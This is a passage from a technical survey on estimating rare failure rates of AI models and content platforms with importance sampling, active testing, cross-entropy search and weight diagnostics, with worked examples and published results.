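Making the classifier ten times as precise hardly helps, because poor precision wastes some labels inside a small group, while each missed failure is hidden among millions of harmless conversations. If the recall is R, the missed failures alone add about √((1 − R)μ/n) to the standard error. For the original classifier, this is 5.0 in 100,000 even if every flag is correct. The high-recall classifier also improves the typical run, in which the tester finds about six failures among 2,000 flagged conversations and misses the rest, making the estimate only about 1% too low.

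A tester who can choose the classifier's threshold should therefore set it low. However, recall is much harder to measure than precision. Judging flagged conversations gives the precision directly, but recall also depends on the number of failures in the unflagged group. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) addresses this problem for a European law that covers how platforms report on their moderation. It proposes estimating recall by stratified sampling, because naive sampling could place a disproportionate burden on companies, and uses Reddit as a case study. Stratifying reduces the work, but the tester still has to look for failures that the classifier missed.

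### Active testing

In the procedures above, the tester fixes every item's chance of selection before judging begins. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that uses the labels collected so far to choose the next item. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the correct answer for each unlabelled item. Comparing this prediction with the tested model's answer gives an expected loss, which is larger for worse errors. The tester draws an item with probability proportional to its expected loss, obtains the true label, retrains the surrogate and draws again. If the predicted losses were exact, a single draw would give the exact average loss, because the weight and the loss would cancel.

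Ordinary importance weights don't work here, since the tester never labels an item twice and the proposal changes after every draw. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) derived the right weights in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. At each step, the tester already has the exact losses of the labelled items and needs to estimate only the total for the rest. The newly drawn item, weighted by the inverse of its chance of being drawn, provides that estimate. Adding the two parts and dividing by the size of the pool gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss at every step. The final estimator combines these so that early and late draws have the same average weight. If the pool has N items and the tester will label M of them, the item drawn at step m with probability q_m has weight

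v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

If every remaining item is equally likely to be drawn, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and all the weights are 1. If M is much smaller than N, the weight is close to the usual 1/(N q_m).

The support condition still applies, so every remaining item needs some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the tester gives some items no chance, the estimate is too low on average by the total loss on those items divided by N.

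In image-classification experiments, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. When the surrogate was a single standard neural network, using its uncertainty to choose items gave worse estimates than random sampling. Such networks can be confident and wrong, and on some images the predicted loss was too low by orders of magnitude. A surrogate made of several separately trained networks caught most of these errors. Kossen and colleagues also gave every item a minimum chance of selection, which limited how large any weight could become.

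Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided this by putting a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then leaving it unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for testing a 70-billion-parameter model. On four text-classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, the method reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling.

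One combination did badly because of mislabelled data. Of the 45 examples on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% had a wrong label. A surrogate that confidently predicts the right answer gives such an example a low chance of selection, so if the example is selected, the large loss from its wrong label also gets a large weight. Berrada and colleagues also devised a way to estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals for the error contained the true value 88% of the time. But resampling can't reveal a kind of failure that is missing from the sample. In 98% of the even-split runs above, it would give the same misleading standard error of about 0.3 in 100,000.

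More recent results are less favourable to weighting each item separately. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the method to models that write out full answers, and it did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, because a few heavily weighted errors dominate the estimate when the surrogate gives a low chance of selection to questions the tested model gets wrong.

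Their alternative is stratified sampling. A small surrogate answers each question ten times, and the questions are sorted into five groups by how much its answers vary in meaning. How often the answers agree also gives a rough σ for each group. They add a constant to it so that questions on which the answers always agree still receive labels. This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling, or 22.9% fewer on average. On the benchmark where they examined allocation most closely, using the rough σ values reduced the average squared error to 83.7% of random sampling's, and the true values would have made it only slightly lower, at 82.8%.

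The choice of error measure may explain part of the disagreement. The two earlier active-testing papers report the median squared error over many runs, while Liu and colleagues report the mean. In the two-group example, switching from naive sampling to the even split cuts the median squared error by almost 90%, because the typical estimate moves from 0 to 2 when the true value is 3. The mean squared error falls by only a third, because an occasional estimate of 52 raises it. For rare failures with serious consequences, the mean is the better measure. All three papers also measured ordinary mistakes on benchmarks, which are far more common than 3 in 100,000, so their savings may not carry over to rare failures.

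### How platforms measure harmful content

Social media companies have used risk-weighted sampling for years to estimate how much harmful content people see. They usually count views instead of posts, so each harmful post adds to the estimate in proportion to its views. Facebook (2019) compares this measure, called prevalence, to the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run such a system daily for over a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Each post's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its number of views that day times a risk score from the company's safety models. New posts without a score get a typical one, so that they stay in the sample. A language model then labels the selected posts, and the system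 weights each by the inverse of its selection probability. Let C be a post's views, Y be 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 otherwise, and p̃ be its selection probability on each draw. The estimate is

Σ (C·Y/p̃) / Σ (C/p̃),

with both sums over the sample. The top estimates the views of violating posts and the bottom estimates all views.

In three policy areas, sampling by risk score as well as views raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. A sample with more violations can still give a worse estimate. Dobi and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 from 300,000 simulated posts, 0.5% of which were violating. Using the score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased violations to 20% of the sample, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score and about 1.6 times as wide as with no score, because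 a few posts with very low scores and very large weights dominated the estimates.

They also tested severely degraded scores. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by 63%. This is reassuring for violations as common as theirs, because even the degraded scores left about 80 violating posts in each sample. The same degradation would be more dangerous if a sample contained only a handful of failures. In production, whenever the safety models change, Pinterest compares estimates based on the old and new scores, which should agree to within sampling error.

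Pinterest doesn't publish its absolute rates. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. By the paper's formulas, detecting a 5% change requires the precision of an unweighted sample with about 900 violations a day. For a failure that occurs 3 times in 100,000, such a sample would need about 30 million labels a day. An AI developer with a few thousand labels therefore shouldn't expect similar precision on a much rarer failure.

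YouTube publishes a similar figure, the Violative View Rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules, excluding spam. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube can use a classifier to measure violations more precisely. It recommends setting the chance of selection by the square-root rule. Stratifying by the classifier's score more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the interval by over 30%.

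Liu also notes that if reviewers start with the riskiest videos and haven't finished when the estimate is due, the missing verdicts will mostly be for low-scoring videos. Dividing by the number of reviewed videos in each group corrects for this, provided that within a group, whether a video was reviewed is unrelated to whether it breaks the rules. Uploaders of banned videos may also learn to evade the classifier, which moves violations into the low-risk group. Liu suggests giving more weight to recent data and drawing between 10% and 50% of the sample from ordinary traffic.

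Liu also found the two-group problem in a simulation. With 1,000 videos, some samples had no violations in the low-risk group, and the standard errors calculated from those samples were on average 40% too small. Even with 10,000 videos, when the low-risk group contains 6.7 violations on average, about a third of samples had five or fewer, and their standard errors were at least 9% too small. Oversampling the risky videos makes this worse because it leaves fewer labels for the low-risk group, where violations are hardest to find.

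## Why the weights can blow up and missed failures stay hidden

In the two-group example, a single unflagged failure raised the estimate from 2 to 52 in 100,000. The tester had set the weights and knew which group had the large ones. But when the proposal is a language model that writes new outputs, nobody can list the large weights in advance, and the largest usually belong to failures that the proposal almost never produces.

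### The ideal proposal

The best proposal for estimating a failure rate is the deployment distribution restricted to failures:

p_F(x) = p(x) f(x)/μ.

Dividing by μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every draw from p_F is a failure, and its weight is p(x)/p_F(x) = μ. The weighted average is therefore exactly μ for any number of draws, even one, so the estimate has zero variance.

In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) describes this proposal as perfect but unattainable. Its formula contains μ, the number the tester is trying to find. Even a tester who can recognise failures still has to draw them in their natural proportions. Drawing from p and keeping only the failures would do that, but at a failure rate of one in a million, it takes a million draws on average to get each failure.

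The formula still shows that a good proposal produces failures often and makes every kind of failure more common by about the same factor. For the average harm H, the ideal proposal is proportional to p(x)h(x) instead. In the earlier example, the ideal proposal would draw almost only wrong refunds for estimating μ and almost only database wipes for estimating H.

### Scarcity and dispersion

Let ρ be the share of draws from q that are failures, and let q_F be q restricted to failures. A failure then has the weight

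w(x) = (μ/ρ) × p_F(x)/q_F(x).

The first factor is the same for all failures. The second is above 1 for kinds of failure that are too rare under q and below 1 for kinds that are too common. The chi-square divergence, χ², measures how much this second factor varies. It is the average of (p_F/q_F − 1)² over failures drawn from q_F, and it is zero when q_F and p_F are the same. The average of w²f under q works out to (μ²/ρ)(1 + χ²). Subtracting μ² and dividing by the number of draws N gives the decomposition that Yang and colleagues use:

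variance of μ̂ = (μ²/N) × [(1 − ρ)/ρ + χ²/ρ].

They call the first term event scarcity and the second weight dispersion.

Suppose the true rate is one in a million, 20% of the draws from q are failures, and χ² is 3. The bracket is then 4 + 15 = 19, and 1,000 draws give a relative standard error of √(19/1,000), or about 14%. Naive sampling has a relative variance of about 1/(Nμ), so it would need about 53 million draws to reach the same error.

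A χ² of 3 is a large mismatch. Suppose an agent destroys a database once in a million runs, and half of those failures come from a delete command and half from a faulty migration script. If 93.3% of the failures under q are delete commands and 6.7% are scripts, χ² is 3. A sample of 1,000 draws will contain about 187 delete-command failures and 13 script failures, yet those 13 account for half of the estimate. Random variation in the number of script failures causes nearly all of the error.

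Making failures more common can therefore make the estimate worse. Suppose further tuning doubles the failure rate under q to 40% but reduces scripts to 1.6% of the failures. χ² then rises to about 15, and the relative error rises from 14% to 20%.

### Long outputs and the number of draws

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the weight of an output is a product with one ratio for each token:

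w(y) = ∏ p(y_t | earlier tokens)/q(y_t | earlier tokens).

Small differences in token probability multiply over the length of an output. If every token of a 200-token output is 5% less likely under q than under p, the output's weight is 1/0.95^200, or about 28,500.

Even ten factors can make the weights too uneven. Owen estimated how often a software project with ten tasks of random length, which takes about 18 days on average, would take more than 70. He first made every task four times as long on average, and one of 10,000 simulated projects carried 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 simulated projects, he got an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1% of that estimate and a variance about 1,200 times lower than naive sampling. Lengthening the other six tasks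 had added variation to the weights while doing little to make a long delay more likely.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved how the number of draws grows with the mismatch. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a rare failure, the relevant divergence is that of p_F from q:

D(p_F‖q) = average of ln[p_F(x)/q(x)] over failures x drawn from p_F.

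A small relative error takes roughly exp(D(p_F‖q)) draws, provided that log(p_F/q) stays close to its average under p_F. With far fewer draws, the estimate will very probably be too low.

Using p instead of p_F as the target would give badly wrong sample sizes. For naive sampling, where q = p, the divergence of p from q is zero, which would imply that one draw is enough. The divergence of p_F from q is ln(1/μ), which correctly gives about 1/μ draws. For the ideal proposal, where q = p_F, the divergence of p from q is infinite because q never produces a harmless output, while the divergence of p_F from q is zero.

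An identity in the proof of a lemma by Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, again separates scarcity from mismatch:

exp(D(p_F‖q)) = (1/ρ) × exp(D(p_F‖q_F)).

KL divergence adds up over tokens. Suppose failures are 200 tokens long, and at each token the next-token probabilities under q diverge from those under p_F by an average of 0.05 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The total is 10 nats, which requires about exp(10), or 22,000, draws. At 400 tokens, the total would be 20 nats, which requires about 485 million draws.

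These figures are very rough. The theorem determines the exponent only to within a few multiples of the typical spread of ln(p_F/q) among failures. If the tokens contribute independently, that spread is about 4.5 in the 200-token example, and shifting the exponent by that much in either direction changes 22,000 to 250 or 2 million. Owen calculates that the companion theorem for self-normalised estimates needs 6.55 trillion times exp(KL) draws to guarantee 95% confidence. The results are useful for understanding how the required number of draws scales, but not for deciding how many to take.

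Budgets based on the variance, by contrast, are often much larger than good performance requires, as Chatterjee and Diaconis note. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that accuracy is guaranteed when the number of draws is well above one plus the chi-square divergence of the target from the proposal. In the 200-token example, that sum is about 190 million if the tokens are independent.

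Beh and colleagues give an exact condition for the estimate to converge. The number of draws must become much larger than p_F(x)/q(x) for almost all failures x drawn from p_F. This is stricter than a condition on an average, which can hide a badly covered class of failures. Suppose scripts make up only one in 100,000 of the failures under q, instead of 6.7%. The KL rule then gives about 800 draws. But for script failures, which are half of all failures in deployment, p_F/q is 250,000, so the tester needs many times 250,000 draws.

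### Effective sample size and its blind spot

With 1,000 draws from this last proposal, about 99.8% of runs contain no script failure. Each of these runs contains about 200 delete-command failures and gives an estimate near 0.5 in a million, half the true rate. Nearly all the other runs contain one script failure, whose weight of 0.25 raises the estimate to about 250 in a million. As in the two-group example, the estimate is unbiased but nearly always too low.

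The usual check on the weights is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative:

n_e = (Σw)²/Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when all weights are the same, and it approaches 1 when one weight dominates. In Owen's first attempt at the software project example, it was 4.9 for 10,000 draws.

The formula treats the weights as fixed and unrelated to the outcomes, which is rarely true. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) conclude in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that its derivation makes too many simplifications for it to be even a reasonable approximation. The formula can greatly understate the precision of a failure-rate estimate. Owen's second attempt had an effective sample size of 7,470, but its estimate was as precise as one from about 250 million naive draws.

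Summing over the failures alone works better here. In the example where χ² is 3, the 200 failures have an effective sample size of about 200/(1 + χ²), or 50. This gives an error of 1/√50, or about 14%, which matches the error calculated from the variance.

But the restricted version fails completely when the sample is missing a class of failures. In a typical run with the last proposal, all 200 failures are delete commands. If their weights are equal, the effective sample size is 200, the maximum possible, and the calculated standard error is about 6%. The χ² estimated from the sample is zero, while the true value is about 25,000. A single script failure would drastically lower the effective sample size, but the sample contains none.

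Yang and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a toy experiment with a proposal that concentrates on one side of the failure region. Most batches contain nothing from the other side, so their chi-square estimates fall far below the true value. Estimates of the reverse KL divergence, the average of ln(q_F/p_F) over failures drawn from q_F, cluster near the truth. Failures that are rare under q hardly affect that average, so the estimate can be accurate even when q almost never produces some of them. In the database example, the reverse KL divergence is about 0.69, and it would be almost the same if q never produced a script failure.

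Failures in real code can also take several forms. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) found in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that reweighted estimates on such tasks were sometimes far from the true failure rate.

Other checks can mislead in a similar way. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, each draw was 100 tosses of a fair coin, weighted to represent 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The average weight should be 1. The standard error calculated from the sample stayed fairly small from one draw to a million, which falsely suggested that the average had converged. They also proved that, for any chosen tolerance, this kind of check will probably pass by some fixed sample size, however poor the proposal is. Their bound on that size is astronomically large, so the objection is more conceptual than practical.

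They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. A share below 1%, for instance, would count as a pass. This check detected the problem with the coins, but they also give a case where it fails. Suppose N numbers are equally likely under q, and one of them has about half of the probability under p. Until that number is drawn, all the weights are equal and the largest share is one divided by the number of draws.

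### Limiting the largest weights

Defensive sampling mixes some of the deployment distribution into the proposal:

q_mix(x) = α p(x) + (1 − α) q(x).

Since q_mix is never less than αp, no weight exceeds 1/α. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) generally sets α between 0.1 and 0.5. With a language model, the tester should choose between p and q once per output. Choosing again at every token would raise the limit to (1/α)^L for an output of L tokens. The weight is p/q_mix whichever model wrote the output, so the tester has to compute the probability of each output under both models.

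Hesterberg tested the idea on a normal variable that exceeds 2.326 with probability 1%. The proposal was the same normal distribution centred at 2.326. The table shows the mean squared error, in squared percentage points, over 2,000 experiments with 40 draws each. The naive figures are exact.

| Proposal | Chance of exceeding 2.326, plain weights | The same, self-normalised | Chance of staying below, plain weights |
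|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 2.475 | 2.475 | 2.475 |
| Shifted | 0.068 | 4.14 | 44,800 |
| Shifted, with 10% from p | 0.075 | 0.240 | 579 |
| Shifted, with 50% from p | 0.13 | 0.16 | 59.4 |

For the rare event, a 10% mixture raised the squared error by about a tenth, and a 50% mixture roughly doubled it. Hesterberg thinks this increase is worth accepting when one sample has to serve several purposes, and the last column shows why. The shifted proposal was excellent for the rare event but useless for the common one, and mixing in p greatly reduced the error for the common event.

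In the database example with χ² = 3, a 10% mixture would raise the relative error only from 13.8% to 14.6%. But it would also offer little protection. The variance is at most about 1/α times that of naive sampling, so the mixture guarantees roughly the accuracy of a naive sample one-tenth the size. With 1,000 draws and a failure rate of one in a million, that guarantee is almost useless. If q never produced script failures, the mixture would make the estimate unbiased again, but a script failure would appear only once in 20 million draws. Mixing in a separate proposal for each known way of failing is more useful. Owen mentions an application to an electrical grid with about 5,000 such proposals. Finding a kind of failure that nobody has thought of still depends on the share drawn from p.

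Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. This lowers the variance, but it also biases the estimated failure rate downward, because it can only reduce the contributions of failures. In the example with χ² = 3, script failures have weights of about 37 in a million. Clipping them at 10 in a million cuts the standard error from 0.14 to 0.05 in a million, but lowers the average estimate from 1 to 0.63 in a million. That is 37% too low, and underestimating the failure rate is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

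Self-normalising divides the sum of the weighted failures by the sum of all the weights, Σwf/Σw, instead of by the number of draws. Pinterest's prevalence estimate has this form, which is useful when the tester knows p/q only up to a constant factor. For rare failures the estimate can be very inaccurate, because the denominator depends on harmless outputs that a good proposal seldom draws. With the ideal proposal every draw is a failure, so the self-normalised estimate is always 100%. In Hesterberg's experiment, self-normalising the estimate from the shifted proposal made its error larger than that of naive sampling.

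Self-normalising also needs the stricter support condition, so q must give harmless outputs some probability too. In Owen's analysis, the best self-normalised proposal draws failures only half the time, and the estimate's relative variance cannot fall below about 4/N. That variance would be acceptable for most purposes, but achieving it requires a proposal designed for self-normalising. Hesterberg recommends plain weights for estimating small probabilities.

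Pareto smoothing adjusts the largest weights less crudely than clipping does. According to *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018), the procedure for S draws is as follows:

1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S. For 1,000 draws, M is about 95.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail of a distribution, to these weights.
3. Replace them with the values expected under the fitted distribution, and leave the other weights unchanged.
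4. Cap every weight at the largest original one.

Pareto-smoothed weights give a smaller mean squared error than plain or clipped weights. The Pareto fit also gives k̂, an estimate of the shape parameter k, which is larger when the tail is heavier. If the true k is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) reports useful accuracy for k̂ up to about 0.7 and unreliable estimates above that. It also recommends computing k̂ for the product of the weight and the quantity of interest, which here means the weights of the failures.

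The method adds some bias because it replaces real weights with fitted values, and it depends on the sample having captured the tail. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) points out that no change to the weights can correct for a proposal that is too far from its target. If all the failures in the sample are delete commands with similar weights, there is no heavy tail to fit, and k̂ gives no warning about the scripts.

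### Fresh draws for the final estimate

Testers usually tune a proposal by sampling from it, looking at the failures and weights, and adjusting it. The final estimate should come from new draws, because tuning favours proposals that happened to look good on the draws used to tune them.

Suppose a tester tries ten equally good proposals for the database example, with 1,000 draws each, and each proposal produces a script failure once in 1,000 draws on average. The delete commands contribute about 0.5 in a million to each estimate, and every script failure adds another 0.5 in a million. About 37% of runs contain no script failure, and these have the smallest standard errors. At least one of the ten runs will have no script failure 99% of the time. If the tester picks the proposal with the smallest standard error and reports the estimate from the same run, that estimate will almost always be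 about half the true rate. An estimate from a fresh sample from the chosen proposal would be correct on average.

Training a proposal on its own failures creates a similar bias. The training makes those outputs more likely under the new q, so weights computed with the new q are too small for outputs sampled from the old one. Hesterberg warns that optimising a proposal on a trial sample causes some bias, particularly when the family of possible proposals is flexible. A language model with trainable parameters is about as flexible as a proposal can be. Yang and colleagues therefore freeze the proposal after training and draw a new sample for the estimate. Reichherzer and colleagues also draw their final outputs independently of the scan they use to choose where to sample.

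This rule requires the tester to discard tuning draws, though not necessarily all of them. If each round's proposal is fixed before the round begins, each round's estimate is unbiased, and the tester can average the estimates with weights chosen in advance. Owen suggests weighting round k by √k, which favours the later and presumably better proposals. Weighting each round by the inverse of its estimated variance is unsafe because that variance tends to be correlated with the estimate, so rounds that missed the heavily weighted failures would count the most.

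Fresh draws cannot restore failures that the tuning has made rarer. Owen shows this with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves the proposal towards the failures, or near-failures, in the latest sample. In his example, a failure occurs when either of two independent normal variables exceeds 6. Over ten rounds of 1,000 draws, the proposal moved towards failures in one variable and away from failures in the other, and the estimated failure rate was about half the true rate.

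## Searching for failure-prone inputs and weighting them back

A tester who can write any input, and knows how often each would occur in deployment, doesn't have to wait for dangerous inputs to appear in a log. The tester can search for inputs on which the system fails, sample more heavily around them, and use the weights to correct for the extra sampling. A common way to do this is the cross-entropy method, which builds a proposal distribution round by round from the failures found so far. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) mentions its use in estimating how often aircraft collision-avoidance systems fail, and calls the rarity of failures a major challenge for the method.

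### The cross-entropy method

The tester first chooses a family of possible proposals, then looks for the member that minimises D(p_F‖q), the KL divergence of p_F from q, where p_F is again the deployment distribution restricted to failures. Only the −ln q(x) part of the divergence depends on q, so the best q has the highest average of ln q(x) over failures drawn from p_F. The tester cannot draw from p_F, but since p_F = p·f/μ, that average equals

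(1/μ) × average under q_t of w(x) f(x) ln q(x), with w(x) = p(x)/q_t(x),

where q_t is the current proposal. The factor 1/μ is the same for every candidate, so the tester can ignore it. If the inputs come from a template with several blanks, and q fills each blank independently, the best q gives every value its weighted share of the failures. The procedure is then:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from q_t, which equals p in the first round, and run the system on them.
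2. Keep the failures and give each one the weight p/q_t.
3. For each blank, work out each value's share of the total weight.
4. Move q_t part of the way towards these shares, and return to step 1.
5. After the last round, mix some of p into the proposal as a defence against large weights, draw the final sample and compute the weighted failure rate.

Suppose a word problem contains a number with 50 equally likely values. A model fails on 4% of the problems in which the number is 35, and on one in 5,000 of the others. It therefore fails on about one in 1,000 problems overall, and 80% of its failures involve 35. A first batch of 10,000 problems contains about eight failures with 35 and two without. Moving the chance of drawing 35 a tenth of the way from 2% towards 80% raises it to 9.8%. The next batch then contains about 39 failures with 35 and still about two without. If these failures were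 counted equally, the share involving 35 would appear to be 96%, and further rounds would gradually remove the other failures from the sample. Weighting corrects this by counting each failure with 35 as about 0.2 of a failure (2% divided by 9.8%), which brings the estimated share back to 80%. After ten rounds, the chance of drawing 35 is about 53%.

In this example, the best share to aim for on 35 is 22% rather than 80%, because the model fails on 35 only some of the time. When failures depend partly on chance, the square-root rule for logged traffic applies here too, and the best proposal over inputs is proportional to p(c)√r(c), where r(c) is the failure rate on input c. With 35 at 22%, the final sample could be about a third the size of a naive one. At 53% it would have to be a little under half the size, and at 80% almost the same size. The two targets are the same only if, on each input,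 the model either always fails or never does.

The family of proposals also matters. If a model fails only when two blanks are both 1 or both 2, a proposal that fills them independently will waste at least half its draws on mixed pairs that don't cause failures. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (Uribe and Papaioannou, 2020) handles inputs with very many dimensions by finding the few directions that affect failure and building the proposal around those.

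### Arithmetic problems with clustered failures

Kim, Gu and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). They turned nine school arithmetic problems into templates, each with roughly 100,000 equally likely variants that differed in names and numbers. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem K times and failed if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

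The failures clustered on a few values. In a template about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when 2/7 of the balls were blue, although the template allowed 31 fractions. In a template about sweetened drinks, 86% of Qwen's failures came from recipes with one part water, because the model tended to convert a cup into 16 teaspoons for no reason. In a harvest template, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when the field measured 35 units, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

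The next table shows how many times more problems naive sampling needed than the method did for an equally narrow confidence interval, when p made up 10% of the final mixture.

| Model and template | Failure rate at K = 16 | Saving, K = 4 | Saving, K = 8 | Saving, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, harvest | 0.095% | 1.06 | 2.75 | 156.22 |
| Qwen, fish | 0.061% | 3.68 | 6.50 | 16.41 |
| Gemini, fish | 0.033% | 0.96 | 4.05 | 5.29 |
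| Gemini, popcorn | 2.6% | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The saving of 156 is an outlier. Across all model-template pairs with measurable failures, the median saving was about 4.6 at the largest K and 2 at the smallest. Kim and colleagues explain that the saving increases because voting removes random slips and leaves systematic errors, which cluster more. The method's target is correct when each problem either always fails or never fails, and voting also brings problems closer to that condition.

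Savings will probably be somewhat smaller in practice. Kim and colleagues tried many combinations of search size and final sample size, kept only those whose 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time, and published the best results. A tester would have to choose the sizes without knowing the true rate. The published figures also depend on reusing draws from the search in the final estimate. Requiring a fresh final sample could cut the savings by up to half.

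"Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. The lowest rate that Kim and colleagues measured was 17 in 100,000. They excluded nine of the 27 pairs of model and template from the comparison because those pairs produced no failures in 100,000 problems. For these pairs, step 2 has no failures to keep, so q never moves away from p. The search is naive sampling until the first failure, which takes 100,000 draws on average at five nines. Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of 5.3 in a million for these pairs, based on a million draws. But those draws reuse stored answers to the same 100,000 or so problems, so they contain less information than a million new answers would.

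When failures cluster, a developer can use the proposal to fix them as well as measure them. Training gpt-oss-20b on more problems that contain 2/7, or adding a check for them, could remove up to 82% of its failures on that template. The remaining failures would be more scattered, so the next search would probably save less.

It is unclear whether failures on open-ended prompts cluster in the same way. Kim and colleagues tested only templates, whose blanks give a ready-made list of features to search. A tester could label ordinary prompts by topic, language or the tools they involve, but a failure might depend on wording that no label captures. Even among the templates, the method had little to gain when failures were scattered, as in Gemini's popcorn problems. Kim and colleagues also expect the method to work less well without voting, and most deployed assistants answer only once.

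### Searching with a graded score

A tester can start searching before seeing any failures if a graded score measures how close each input came to failing. For example, the tester can keep the worst 1% of each batch and refit the proposal to those inputs, so the next batch comes closer to failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes this as fitting the proposal to a sequence of increasingly rare intermediate failure regions.

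A language model computes such a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. At its most predictable setting, it writes the token with the highest logit. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a particular token would have the highest logit. They used small models with one, two and four layers, or stages of processing, and drew inputs from eight formally specified distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words. In every distribution, each token was independent of the others.

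To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about 2^16 (65,536) model calls. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in the large sample, so even that sample leaves the probabilities of the rarest tokens uncertain by about half.

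Their simpler search keeps the tokens independent. For position i it uses

q_i(c_i) ∝ p_i(c_i) × exp(s_i(c_i)/T),

where s_i(c_i) estimates how much putting token c_i in that position raises the target's logit, and T controls how far q moves from p. The estimate comes from the gradient, which measures how the logit responds to small changes in the input. The other search uses the target's logit M(c) on the whole input:

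q(c) ∝ p(c) × exp(M(c)/T).

This can capture combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match. Sampling directly from this q is impossible, so the search uses a random walk that changes one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change so that, in the long run, it visits inputs in proportion to their probability under q.

Wu and Hilton compared these searches with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare target output, without searching for an input that produces that output. One version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other splits the model's final internal state into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines each first part with every second part across the inputs.

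They scored each estimate μ̂ of a true probability μ by μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate and penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The table gives the average scores over the eight distributions. It uses the best constant guess in place of naive sampling, because naive sampling would almost never turn up such rare tokens within the budget.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
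|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both searches beat both kinds of extrapolation on average. The independent-token search got worse as the models grew, but the random walk did not. Wu and Hilton attribute the decline to interactions between tokens. But the errors were still large. A score of 1.48 means an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. Results also varied by distribution. On the four-layer model, the random walk scored 0.55 on one kind of structured prompt and 2.19 on Spanish text, where the independent-token search did better.

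The scores also include a correction that a tester could not make in the same way. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Without a brute-force sample, a tester would have to fit that curve to more common outputs and hope it also applied to rare ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem with new scoring rules and a splitting method.

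A single token is a much easier target than a harmful plan, which may take hundreds of tokens and has no logit of its own. Wu and Hilton acknowledge this, and note that a filter could block a dangerous single-token output. They also point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute p/q for each prompt. This is hard for most methods because attackers do not usually record how likely they were to try each prompt.

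### Learning from weaker agents

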